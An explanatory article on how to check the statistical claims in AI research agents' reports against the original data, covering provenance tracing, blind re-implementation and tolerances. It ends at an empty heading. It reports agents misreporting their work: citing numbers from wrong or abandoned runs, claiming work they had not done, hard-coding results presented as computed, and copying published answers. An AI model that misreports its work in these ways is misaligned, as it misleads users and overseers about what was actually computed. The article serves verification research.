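# Checking AI research agents' data-analysis claims against the original data

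## What is being checked when an AI agent reports a statistical result?

An AI research agent is a language model that plans an analysis, writes and runs code on data, and reports the findings with little or no human help. A user gives it a dataset and a question, and minutes or hours later receives a written report containing correlations, regression coefficients and p-values. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which works on a dataset for up to 12 hours before it writes its reports. To check an agent's work, an independent person or program tests each statement in the report against the data. A claim here means one such checkable statement, usually a number together with the quantity it supposedly describes.

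An agent's claim can be false even when a checker finds the reported value, such as 0.42, in an output file. The value may belong to a different outcome or to a run that the agent later abandoned.

### From the data file to the sentence

Suppose a clinic gives an agent two files. One lists the patient number, date and length of each physiotherapy session. The other lists every patient's score on a mobility scale three months later. The agent's report contains the sentence "Weekly hours of physiotherapy predict mobility (b = 0.42, p = 0.04)". Most claims of the form "X predicts Y" are produced in a similar way, from raw records to a reported statistic.

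The two files are the original data, meaning the least processed version of the data that the agent received. They can already contain errors. A clerk may have typed two patients' scores into each other's rows (a record swap). Or the clinic may use a scale on which high scores mean poor mobility while the agent assumes the opposite (reverse coding), so the agent's conclusion is backwards even though its arithmetic is correct.

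Next the agent cleans and merges the data. It adds up the sessions for each of 66 patients, drops six who have no follow-up score, and joins the two files on the patient number. Mistakes here are easy to miss because the code usually runs without an error. If the clinic typed 99 for "not measured", a script that treats the column as ordinary numbers will count 99 as an excellent score. If the clinic has two branches and each numbers its patients from 1, the join can match one patient's physiotherapy sessions with another patient's mobility score.

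This step produces the analysis dataset, the cleaned and merged table on which the agent computes its final statistics. In this example, it has 60 rows, one per patient. Most problems at this stage involve using the wrong version of the table. For example, the agent saves a table, finds a bug, saves a corrected table, and then fits the model to the old one.

Fitting the statistical model involves choosing which column to use, which other variables to hold constant, and whether to treat the rows as independent of one another (they aren't if some patients appear twice). The code writes the coefficient and its p-value to an output file, which a later run may overwrite. The language model then generates the sentence that reports the result, and nothing forces that sentence to match the file. The number in it may come from a neighbouring run (a misattributed number) or from no computation at all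 (a fabricated number). The language model may also change "predicts" to "improves", which is a causal claim that a regression on these two files cannot support.

Readers of published research rarely see the steps between the data and the report. *The Data Science Pipeline*, a lecture on reproducible research, shows the author working from data to report and the reader working backwards from the report. They meet at the analysis dataset and the code that ran on it, because, the lecture explains, raw data are often impractical to obtain. This compromise is reasonable when the author is a human at another university. It is less suitable for an agent, because the user normally still has the original files and the agent has just built the analysis dataset itself, so that dataset needs checking too. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter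 approach, a system for reproducing social-science papers that selects the least pre-processed data available, though starting that far back creates other difficulties.

### What the numbers mean

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two variables follow a straight line together. For n patients with values x and y, standard deviations SD(x) and SD(y), which measure how widely the values spread, and averages x̄ and ȳ,

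$$r=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{SD(x)}\cdot\frac{y_i-\bar{y}}{SD(y)}$$

A patient who is above average on both variables, or below average on both, adds a positive amount to the sum, while a patient who is above average on one and below average on the other adds a negative amount. The result always lies between −1 and +1 and has no units.

The regression coefficient b is the slope of the best-fitting line, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the data points. Unlike r, b has units. In the clinic's case, 0.42 means that patients with one more weekly hour of physiotherapy scored 0.42 points higher on average. With a single predictor, b equals r multiplied by the standard deviation of y and divided by the standard deviation of x. If the session file records minutes and the agent doesn't convert them to hours, b shrinks from 0.42 to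 0.007 but r and the p-value stay the same, so a checker who compares only p-values would miss the error.

The standard error estimates how much b would vary from one sample of patients to the next. Let it be 0.20. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives the t statistic, here 0.42 / 0.20 = 2.10. Penn State's *Linear Regression Foundations* gives a second formula that yields the same t from the correlation and the number of rows n:

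$$t=\frac{b}{SE(b)}=\frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

With 60 patients and t = 2.10, r must be about 0.27. Its square is 0.07, so physiotherapy hours account for about 7% of the variation in mobility in this model. The relationship is weaker than the fairly confident sentence reporting it suggests.

The p-value comes from comparing t with what chance would produce. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. The model here includes the null hypothesis that the true slope is zero. If that model held, 4% of samples of 60 patients would give a t of at least 2.10 in either direction. This does not mean the null hypothesis has a 4% chance of being true, because the p-value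 is calculated by assuming that it is true.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation, including assumptions about the analyst's behavior, such as that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. An agent can break that assumption in a minute. Suppose it tried 20 unrelated outcomes, none of them connected with physiotherapy. The chance that at least one would come out below p = 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The reported 0.04 would then be calculated correctly but nearly worthless as evidence. This is why Wasserstein and Lazar insist that readers must know at least how many analyses the researcher conducted, which ones, and how the researcher chose which to report.

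A 95% confidence interval uses the same numbers to give a range. For the clinic it is 0.42 ± 2.00 × 0.20, which runs from 0.02 to 0.82. If analysts built such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, on average 95% of them would contain the true slope. The 95% describes that long series of intervals, not any single one. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that people commonly miss this distinction. The clinic's data fit a benefit of almost zero about as well as they fit one nearly twice the reported size.

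### Four kinds of check

"We checked the result" can mean several different things. *A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2025) distinguishes mainly between reproducibility, which uses the same data as the original study, and replicability, which uses new data. It divides reproducibility into three types: running the original code again (computational reproducibility), rebuilding the analysis without the original code or the exact dataset it ran on (recreate reproducibility), and varying the analytical decisions (robustness reproducibility). Shorter names for these are a re-run, a re-implementation and a robustness check. Replication tests the same hypothesis as the original study, with either the same design and analysis or different ones.

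The four reach different stages of the route from file to sentence, and where the checker starts makes a difference as well.

| Check | Starting point | What it can test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run of the final script | Analysis dataset, agent's code | Whether the code yields the number in the report | A bad merge, a wrong model |
| Re-run of everything | Original data, agent's code | Also whether the cleaning code yields the analysis dataset | Any mistake written into the code |
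| Re-implementation of the model | Analysis dataset, new code | The model fit | A bad merge |
| Re-implementation of everything | Original data, new code | Cleaning, merging and model fit | Errors in the original data, a poor choice of method |
| Robustness check | Same data, altered choices | Whether the finding depends on one particular choice | Errors that every version shares |
| Replication | New data | Whether the hypothesis holds elsewhere | The stage at which a failed claim went wrong |

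In the example of the clinic's faulty join, rerunning the final script returns b = 0.42 again, because the script starts from a table in which the wrong people are already paired. Rerunning the whole chain also returns 0.42, because the code repeats the faulty join. Only someone who writes a new merge from the original files, and notices that patient 14 exists twice, will get a different answer. In the working-paper version of their framework, Dreber and Johannesson (2023) accordingly distinguish the case where the checker has the analysis dataset but no code from the case where the checker has neither, which they treat as the most challenging.

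A re-run is the least demanding of the four checks, but work by human authors has often failed it. Dreber and Johannesson recount a 1986 attempt in which three economists sought data and code for 54 macroeconomics papers, obtained both for nine, and reproduced two. Results have improved since. *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, 2026) covers 110 recent articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. Over 85% of the claims were computationally reproducible, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in robustness checks. A finding that can be reproduced may therefore still not survive a different but equally defensible analysis.

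Such choices can change a result substantially. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. One was to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, the other was to find no link, and both had to use defensible methods. The first agent reported p = 0.0006 and the second p = 0.855. The effect sizes conflict less than the p-values do. Per 10 units of vitamin D, the first agent's estimate was −0.045 points on the depression questionnaire, and the second agent's interval, converted to the same units, ran from −0.050 to +0.060. The second analysis was therefore too imprecise to detect or rule out the first agent's effect. Still, re-running either script should only reproduce its own result, and a reader who saw only one report would not know about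 the other.

The checker has the same freedom and could keep trying specifications until the result no longer holds. *A Protocol for Structured Robustness Reproductions and Replicability Assessments* (Ankel-Peters, Brodeur and colleagues, 2025) therefore has checkers begin with a computational reproduction and write down their robustness tests before running them.

### What changes when the author is an agent

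An agent is easier to check than a person in one respect, because everything it does passes through a computer and the operator can keep every script, intermediate table and failed attempt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning traces, including the plans it rejected, and that those who deploy agents protect the logs against tampering. Without a record of the rejected plans, a reader can't tell whether a reported p-value of 0.04 came from the first analysis the agent tried or the twentieth.

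The volume of code an agent writes makes its results harder to check. Mitchener and colleagues report an average of 42,000 lines of code per run of their system, spread over 166 separate data-analysis sessions, and nobody reads that much code to check a four-page report. Fa and Culjak argue that human time used to limit how many plausible analyses anyone could produce, which kept the total near what reviewers could handle, and that agents have removed this limit. They also note that agents reduce the effort of attempting refutations just as sharply, so a missing check has become harder to excuse.

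The code will show which six patients were excluded from the clinic's table, but whether the exclusion was sensible depends on the reason. A human analyst may have forgotten the reason, but can at least try to recall it. UCSF Decision Lab's *Reliability and Open Science*, a university laboratory's handbook, warns lab members that people overestimate how well they will remember such details, and tells them to record decisions like leaving out outliers, with the reasons. An agent questioned in a new session, without its old log, has no record of the decision but may still produce a fluent explanation. A reasoning trace from the time of the decision is better, though the model generated that text too, and the code may not do what the trace describes. It is safer to treat the stated reason as another claim to check and look at the six patients' rows.

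A complete log of the clinic's analysis will contain 0.42, quite possibly several times, from different models and different versions of the table. Before recomputing anything, the checker has to find out which of these results the agent reported.

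## Can a reported number be traced to the run it describes?

Suppose the clinic's agent fitted its model twice. The first time, it used a table in which the code 99, meaning "not measured", still counted as a mobility score, and it got b = 0.418 with p = 0.04. It then noticed the mistake, corrected the table, refitted the model and got b = 0.231 with p = 0.25. In the report, the agent describes the corrected table but gives the first result, rounded to b = 0.42.

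The 0.42 comes from the first run, not the run the claim describes, and the corrected data give no clear evidence that physiotherapy hours predict mobility. A checker who searches the output files for 0.42 will still find it in the first run's file and may well accept the claim.

Recomputing the number first doesn't settle the matter either. Re-running the first script returns 0.42, which seems to confirm the report, but re-running the second returns 0.23, and the checker can't tell whether the code, the software or the report is at fault. So the checker first needs to establish the number's provenance, the recorded path from the reported number back to the data, code and run that produced it.

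### A benchmark that kept the working files

Detailed evidence on misattributed numbers comes from a benchmark whose developers released the agents' papers and working files. For this benchmark, described in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and defined what each had to achieve to succeed. Nearly all of these scientists had ties to US national laboratories. Nine agents then attempted all 15 follow-ups, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper with its code and execution logs.

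A language model, GPT-6 Astra, graded each of the 135 submissions four times against a list of criteria, and a majority of the four gradings decided each criterion. The integrity gate checks, among other things, whether the numbers in the paper trace to the logs, and failing any one of its criteria fails the whole submission. Only 21 submissions passed. Among the 114 that failed, Lee and colleagues counted 90 in which the paper and the code didn't match, 85 with numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 in which the agent claimed work it had not done (many submissions had more than one of these faults). Only two contained results that the agent had typed into the code and presented as computed. GPT-6 Astra, which also took part as an agent, met 98% of the integrity criteria but still failed the gate on 4 of its 15 papers.

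That model was therefore grading its own papers, and they passed more often than any other agent's. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tested how much the choice of judge matters by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 of them, where the official judge had passed 6, and the two agreed on 22 of the 30. The pass rate therefore depends on the judge, but at least on this small sample, both judges ranked the agents' makers in the same order, with OpenAI's agents cleanest.

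Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the second judge graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once. When Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 52 submissions four times each, it gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 69% of them, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Misattributed or fabricated?

A failed gate doesn't distinguish a misattributed number from a fabricated one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke down all 540 released judgments, four for each submission, by criterion. Criteria that compare the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, criteria about tracing numbers 38%, and criteria aimed at overt cheating, such as typing in results by hand, about 1%. In a typical failure, an agent writes that it trained a model for 400 passes through the data when the log shows 320, or reports ten repetitions after running nine.

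Annotators then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding passage and the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files, and could open other files. Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 real claims. The annotators traced 158 of these to the right result. Another 47 had a value that appeared in the files only for a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source in the files.

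That makes 53 unsupported numbers, 47 of them present in the files under the wrong description. The sample deliberately over-represented some kinds of claim. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the share at 81%, or about four in five. These are some of the mix-ups they found:

| What the agent reported | What the value was in its files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
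| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline method |
| An average error over three repetitions | The error from one repetition |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

The six numbers without a source were not necessarily fabricated. An agent may have computed a value and never saved it, and some of the six were quoted from earlier literature.

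The last row of the table shows a weakness in the four-in-five figure. The files don't show whether the agent mistook a timer reading for a multiplier or made up 1.57 and happened to match a number that was there. Such coincidences are common. Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly shifted reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, and found that 88% of the shifted values still matched something in the files. Most invented numbers would match something too, and an annotator would then have labelled them as coming from the wrong source. Four in five is therefore the share of unsupported numbers that occur somewhere in the files, and the share that agents really misattributed could be lower. The kinds of matches found do favour misattribution, though. Only a few were to unrelated lines like the timer, and many were to a closely related quantity, such as the baseline's score, which an agent could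 easily confuse with the right one.

The same coincidences make a simple search for the value nearly useless as a check. The search accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the first labelled sample and 87% of those in a second sample held back for testing.

### Comparing the words as well as the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a reported number with the words that label the matching value in the files. It uses no language model and gives the same result each time it runs on the same input.

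The program first collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It stores each number with the surrounding 160 characters or, if the number is in a table, with the row label, column header and caption. It also collects every number in the agent's result files, with its label and file path. This second set excludes numbers from the agent's code, notes and paper, because a number that the agent only wrote down isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

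Next, the program looks for the reported number in the files. A value matches if it rounds to the reported number at the reported precision, so 0.418 matches 0.42. For percentages, 0.0804 also matches 8.04%. The program sets aside long data dumps because they contain almost any number. If it finds no match outside those dumps, it marks the claim "untraced".

For each remaining match it computes a score. Let C be the set of content words around the reported number and E the set of words in the label and file path of the matching value. Then

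$$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The numerator counts the words that the two sets share. The denominator grows with the total number of words, so a long, vague label doesn't score well merely because it has more words to match. The program certifies a claim only if the best match scores at least 0.12. In one paper, an agent reported that an entropy measure rose to 0.8749 bits, and the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value occurred 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program did not certify the claim. The annotators independently judged the first number traceable and the second misattributed.

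The last step guards against coincidence. The program repeats the scoring for ten decoys, false values close to the reported one. For 0.42 these are 0.40, 0.44, 0.38, 0.46 and so on, out to 0.32 and 0.52. It then calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of decoys that score at least as high as the reported value}}{1+\text{number of decoys}}$$

and certifies the claim only if p is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, the reported value has to beat all of them, which gives p = 1/11. If a decoy does as well, the files contain so many similar numbers under similar labels that the match means little.

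The word score alone was right for 92% of the real, labelled claims it accepted, and adding the decoys did not improve that figure. But the decoys did reduce the share of deliberately wrong values that the program certified, from 19% to 1.3%. They would therefore matter most with an agent that invented its numbers.

The program would probably get the clinic's case wrong. The sentence "Weekly hours of physiotherapy predict mobility" has five content words. If the agent saved its first result under the label "hours_coef" in a file called "run1/mobility", that gives four words: run1, mobility, hours and coef. The two sets share "hours" and "mobility" and contain seven different words in total, so the score is 2/√(7 × 5), or about 0.34. Unless a decoy scores as high, the program certifies 0.42. Both runs measured the same thing and differ only in the version of the table, which appears in neither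 the sentence nor the label. Comparing words can expose a standard deviation reported as a mean, but it can't distinguish two runs with the same labels.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The program certified 85 of the labelled claims, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). In the held-back sample, 27 of the 29 certified claims were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before they labelled any claims, so they could not have tuned them to the labels. However, they labelled the claims themselves, though without seeing the program's verdicts.

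The tradeoff is low coverage, since the program certifies only about 23% of the real claims and about a third of the traceable ones. The annotators could trace 80 of the 126 labelled claims it left uncertified, so treating all 126 as false would have been wrong for most of them.

The researchers examined 37 traceable claims that the program had failed to certify. In 13 cases the program found the right entry, but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and the extra words reduced the overlap. In 6 cases the decoys matched equally well, as happens in large grids of similar results. In the other 18 a different entry scored higher, often a log line or something with a generic label. A person has to check each uncertified number, and will often find that the agent reported it correctly.

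A language model can read a clumsy label in context, which might make it better suited to the task. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same labelling guide, passages and matching entries that the human annotators had seen. The table compares the three methods on all 211 real claims.

| Method | Traceable claims accepted (of 158) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 158 (100%) | 50 (94%) |
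| Program with word score and decoys | 78 (49%) | 7 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 (95%) | 19 (36%) |

The language model accepts nearly all the sound claims, but it also accepts almost three times as many bad ones as the program does. All 19 of its mistakes were misattributed numbers, apparently because it accepts plausible-looking sources too readily. The two methods work well together. Of the 129 claims not used in tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. A sensible procedure is to let the program certify what it can, then use the language model to sort the rest for human review. However, the language model was given only the candidate entries that the program had found, so its judgments aren't fully independent of the program's.

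The researchers also ran the program on 99 whole submissions, which contained 14,577 numbers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in those of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The averages for the other seven agents ranged from 8% to 17%. The official judge had given the Claude Opus 5.5 agent good scores, but the program certified only 14% of the agent's numbers, although 99% of all its numbers appeared somewhere in its files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge checked a few headline numbers, which the agent had reported correctly, and missed problems in the rest.

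Some agents may also simply label their files more clearly, and the labelled sample does not rule this out. The researchers reject this explanation because, among traceable claims in that sample, the program certified about the same share for GPT-5.6 Sol (50%) as for the others (49%). But they had drawn about 40% of each submission's sample from numbers the program had already certified, which brings the two percentages closer together whatever the true difference is.

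### Recording the path while the agent works

All these methods try to reconstruct where a number came from after the run. The alternative is to record this as the agent works. *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (2024), by Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony, presents an early system that does so, called data-to-paper. It leads language models through a fixed series of steps, from exploring a dataset to writing the paper, and gives each step only selected results from earlier ones. This lets the software track the source of each number in the text. A reader can click any number in the finished manuscript and follow links to a note showing any formula applied, then to the table, the output file behind the table, and the lines of code that produced the file. In the clinic's report, a click on 0.42 would lead to the script that loads the uncorrected table.

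Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, extend the idea from numbers to citations, conclusions and descriptions of methods. Their standard, Chain-of-Evidence, requires every claim to lead through recorded steps to a source. Their system first drafts an outline in which each factual claim is tagged with its evidence, such as a line in the experiment log. Software then checks that the tagged sources exist and that the main score is the one from the best run. After the system has written the paper, a second check compares each claim with its tagged evidence, and the system corrects or removes claims that fail.

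Of 639 numbers in 15 papers, 627 (98%) matched the log lines their tags pointed to. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU". The test is loose, though. It allows a difference of 5%, so 0.42 would pass against a logged 0.40. It also compares each number only with the line the system cited, so for any number other than the main score, a tag that points to the wrong run would pass if the value there agrees.

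The researchers also audited 75 papers, 15 from their own system, ScientistOne, and 15 from each of four others, all on optimization problems from computer systems research. They checked each paper's main score by re-running the submitted code, except on one of the five problems, where the score depends on hardware speed. That left 12 papers per system. Re-running the code confirmed all 12 scores from ScientistOne, 11 from DeepScientist, 9 from AI-Researcher, and 5 each from AutoResearchClaw and AI Scientist-v2. The ranking deserves some caution, because the researchers built the top system and had to adapt the others to problems those systems weren't designed for. The individual errors are more solid evidence, because human reviewers confirmed each one.

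Four of those errors were scores from the wrong run, all in papers by AI Scientist-v2. In one, the submitted solution scored 22.79, but the paper gives 25.39. Meng and colleagues traced the higher number to an ablation, an experiment in which the agent removed part of the method to see what would change. The system had picked its final solution from the early stages, but the language model that wrote the paper was given summaries of every stage and used a number from the wrong one. Searching the files for 25.39 would not have exposed the error, because the number does appear there. In another of the four papers, the reported score was worse than the true one, so the errors did not all favour the agent.

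A paper can report an accurate score and still misdescribe the method behind it. AutoResearchClaw reported a score for its scheduling method, STAR, that was within 3% of the re-run. It also described a fast way to estimate costs without running the full simulator, but the submitted code has no such shortcut and runs the full simulator at every step.

Several designs from 2026 address the clinic's problem of an outdated run more directly. *RIDAR* (2026) describes an auditor that follows an agent as it works and requires a recorded origin for every number. A run that the agent has since replaced stays invalid, however the agent words the report, and the auditor must consult the original record instead of a summary. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent stores each claim with its evidence in records that it can add to but not rewrite. It also keeps a list of file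 hashes, short codes computed from each file's contents that change if the file does. A single command regenerates all the reported numbers without calling a language model. If that command used the clinic's corrected table, it would print 0.23, and the mismatch with the report would be obvious.

*From Prose to Properties* (2026) attaches a small test to each claim, which a computer can run to decide whether the evidence passes. It also keeps the claim's original wording so that a reviewer can see whether the test fits. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes linked records that a reviewer can search for unsupported claims, such as a reported gain of 4.2 percentage points that isn't in the experiment log. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, this second paper describes a checker but doesn't build or test it. Their own program works on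 the files that agents already leave behind. They advise developers to give results descriptive labels and to have software insert the numbers into the report from the result files, so that the language model doesn't retype them.

An analysis can be wrong even when all of these records are available. Ifargan and colleagues tested data-to-paper, with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, on two files about coronavirus infections among healthcare workers. Without human help, the system made major errors, either incorrectly merging the two files or incorrectly combining the time intervals. Links from the numbers to the code would have led a reader to the faulty lines, but the reader would still have had to recognize the error.

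## How are a coefficient and its p-value recomputed independently?

After tracing 0.42 to its run, a checker still has to recompute it to find out whether the run computed the right thing. The clinic's checker has the two original files, the agent's code and the agent's description of its method. It makes sense to start by re-running the agent's code and finish with entirely new code, because a re-run takes minutes and a failure there can explain the problem before anyone writes a new analysis.

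### Fixing the data and re-running the code

Both analyses must start from the same data. Clinics correct and re-export their records, so the session file on the server today may differ from the one the agent read last month. The checker computes a hash of each original file and compares it with the hash in the agent's log. If the hashes match, the files are, for all practical purposes, identical. If they differ, the data may still be the same, because opening and re-saving a spreadsheet can change its hash. The checker then compares the number of rows, the column names and the total of each numeric column.

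The checker then re-runs the agent's code in a clean environment, either a fresh computer or an isolated software container. It should hold the original files, the scripts and the same software versions, but none of the tables the agent saved along the way. The script that produced 0.42 loads the uncorrected table, so it prints 0.42 again if that table is still on the disk. Without that table, the script either stops with an error, because the cleaning code no longer produces it, or loads the corrected table and prints 0.23, so the checker sees the problem either way.

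Running the code more than once is useful because it shows whether the results repeat. An ordinary regression gives identical results each time, but code that uses random numbers, for instance to fill in missing values, may not. The spread between runs then shows how close a match the checker can expect. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), a test of agents on published studies, includes only tasks whose code gave identical results in three manual runs.

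### Writing the analysis again without seeing the result

A re-run repeats any mistake in the code, so the next step is to re-implement the analysis. The person or program writing the new code should not know the reported result. Anyone who knows that the target is 0.42 will be tempted to adjust the code until it prints 0.42. In early tests of Kohler and colleagues' system for reproducing social-science papers, agents that could see the published results often just copied them.

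In the final system, a language model reads the paper and describes the data, the cleaning steps and the statistical model behind each table, leaving out all results. Another step copies the tables and blanks out their values, leaving only the row and column labels. The agent receives the description, the blank tables and the least processed data available, and must write a Python script that fills in each table. The researchers applied this to 48 economics and political science papers with 222 tables, which contained 14,214 values, including 5,149 regression coefficients. Human reproducers had already confirmed that the papers' original code yields the published results.

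The agents were not allowed to read files outside their own folder or look up the paper online. The papers and the original code were on the same machine, so the researchers had to check for violations. A program searched the logs for forbidden file paths and web addresses, and a language model reviewed them for other breaches. The model flagged too much, so the researchers inspected the serious cases themselves and repeated any run in which information had leaked. A separate audit looked for hard-coded results, meaning numbers typed into a script instead of calculated. It rated 293 runs clean and 42 not fully clean. The 42 received lower grades on average, so there is no sign that hard-coding inflated the results overall.

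The models could also have memorized some papers during training. Kohler and colleagues compared five papers published before the models' training data ended with five published afterwards and found no significant difference, though ten papers are too few to rule out memorization. Someone checking a single claim can get better isolation more simply by never putting the agent's report on the second worker's machine.

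The researchers tested seven combinations of a language model and a scaffold, the software through which the model runs code and handles files. For the three best at recovering the sign, 85% to 91% of the reproduced coefficients had the same sign as the original, whereas always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The best combination, GPT-5.4 with the OpenCode scaffold, got over 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 original standard errors of the published value. The strongest agents matched more than 40% of coefficients exactly after rounding. All these figures exclude coefficients that the agent failed to produce, about one in seven for the best combination.

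Since the original code for all 48 papers reproduces the published numbers, these failures are weak evidence that those numbers are wrong. They come mostly from mistakes by the agents, gaps in the descriptions and missing data. A checker should therefore not reject a claim just because one re-implementation gives a different result.

Repeating the re-implementation helps because an agent's results can vary between runs. Kohler and colleagues had two agents reproduce 20 papers three times each. Between runs by the same agent, 25% to 32% of paired estimates of the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. If a blind re-implementation of the clinic's analysis gives −0.05 instead of 0.42, it is sensible to run several more before suspecting the report. It is better to use models from different companies, since agents built by the same company were especially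 likely to receive the same grade on a paper and may misread a description in the same way.

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a capable model misses when it only reads an agent's analysis to look for mistakes, which would be cheaper than recomputing the results. Its software builds test questions for AI agents from company filings, court documents and similar sources. One agent writes a reference analysis. A second agent receives the objective, the evidence and a neutral description of each value it must find, but not the values. It derives them from the evidence and reports a gap wherever the evidence doesn't determine an answer. A third agent compares the two analyses.

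The researchers took 133 defects that this blind reproduction had exposed and gave the uncorrected analyses to an inspector model that could see the full analysis and the evidence. A second inspector, given the first one's report, then checked them again. Together they found 57% of the defects, partly identified 11% and missed 32%. They caught most of the arithmetic errors and missing evidence. They did worst when an analysis was internally consistent but the same evidence also supported a different answer, because nothing in such an analysis looks wrong to a reader.

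The test favoured blind reproduction because it included only defects that blind reproduction had already found. An inspector might catch other defects that a second worker would miss. But 29 of the 42 defects that the inspectors missed entirely had required a change to the main conclusion, so inspection alone is a poor substitute for blind reproduction.

A blind agent can still be misled by the material it receives. Chen and colleagues describe a banking question where the second agent reproduced the reference answer, even though a source outside the selected evidence supported a different valid answer. The second agent checking the clinic's claim therefore needs the two original files, not the merged table.

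### How close is close enough?

Fitting an ordinary regression involves no randomness, so two people who fit the same model to the same table should get coefficients that agree to many decimal places. A recomputed coefficient should therefore round to the reported one. If the reported coefficient is 0.42, the recomputed value should be between 0.415 and 0.425.

Checkers often use a looser tolerance, either because the code involves random numbers or because they are comparing thousands of values at once. If b is the reported coefficient and b* the recomputed one, they can measure the difference in absolute terms, as a share of the reported value, or in units of the reported standard error:

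$$|b^*-b|,\qquad \frac{|b^*-b|}{|b|},\qquad \frac{|b^*-b|}{SE(b)}$$

The table applies each measure to the clinic's reported 0.42 and the 0.231 that the corrected data give.

| Measure | Difference between 0.42 and 0.231 | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.189 points per weekly hour | When the units change: per weekly minute, the same gap is only 0.003 |
| Percentage | 45% | When the reported value is close to zero |
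| Standard errors | 0.95 | When the standard error is very large or very small |

An absolute tolerance only makes sense for a particular unit. A tolerance of 0.01 is fairly strict for a coefficient of 0.42 per hour. But the same coefficient is 0.007 per minute, so a recomputed value of zero would be within the tolerance.

Kohler and colleagues graded each value mainly by percentage difference. A difference below 2% earned an A, below 20% a B, below 40% a C and below 60% a D. A larger difference or the wrong sign earned an E, and a missing value earned an F. The clinic's 0.231 would get a D.

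Percentage differences become erratic near zero, so for published values smaller than 0.001 the researchers used absolute differences instead and gave an A to any difference below 0.002. This creates an odd jump in grades at the 0.001 boundary. If the published value is 0.0009 and the agent gets 0.0018, the grade is an A. If the published value is 0.0011 and the agent gets 0.0018, the difference is 64% and the grade is an E, although the two numbers are closer together.

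Their grading also allows the reproduced value to be rescaled when it is off by roughly a power of ten, for example because the paper reports dollars and the data are in cents. That is reasonable for measuring how well agents write code, but too lenient for checking a claim, because the unit is part of the claim. "0.42 points per hour" is false if the right answer is 4.2.

Averages can hide errors too. Kohler and colleagues converted the grades to numbers, from 5 for an A to 1 for an E, and averaged them for each table, ignoring missing values. A table with nine As and one E averages 4.6, which still counts as an A, even if the E was given to the main coefficient because its sign was wrong. Someone checking a particular claim should look at the cell the claim is based on.

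Standard errors are a poor unit for the difference, although they relate it to the uncertainty of the estimate. They measure how much b would vary between samples of patients, and here both analyses use the same patients. A rule that accepts any difference under 1.96 standard errors would count 0.231 as a successful reproduction of 0.42, although the p-value has gone from 0.04 to 0.25. It would accept any value between 0.03 and 0.81. With millions of rows, the same rule can reject a correct reproduction. If the standard error is 0.0001, rounding a coefficient to two decimals can shift it by up to 50 standard errors.

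The figure of over 80% from Kohler and colleagues is therefore the share of coefficients that were roughly compatible with the originals. About 40% matched exactly, which is closer to the share that would pass a strict check on identical data.

The checker should write down the tolerance before seeing the recomputed value. In the system that Chen and colleagues built, the comparing agent may never widen a tolerance to turn a difference into a match. The checker should compare the number of rows, the coefficient, the standard error and the p-value separately, starting with the number of rows because it has to match exactly and a discrepancy there often explains discrepancies in the other values.

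### Finding the first difference

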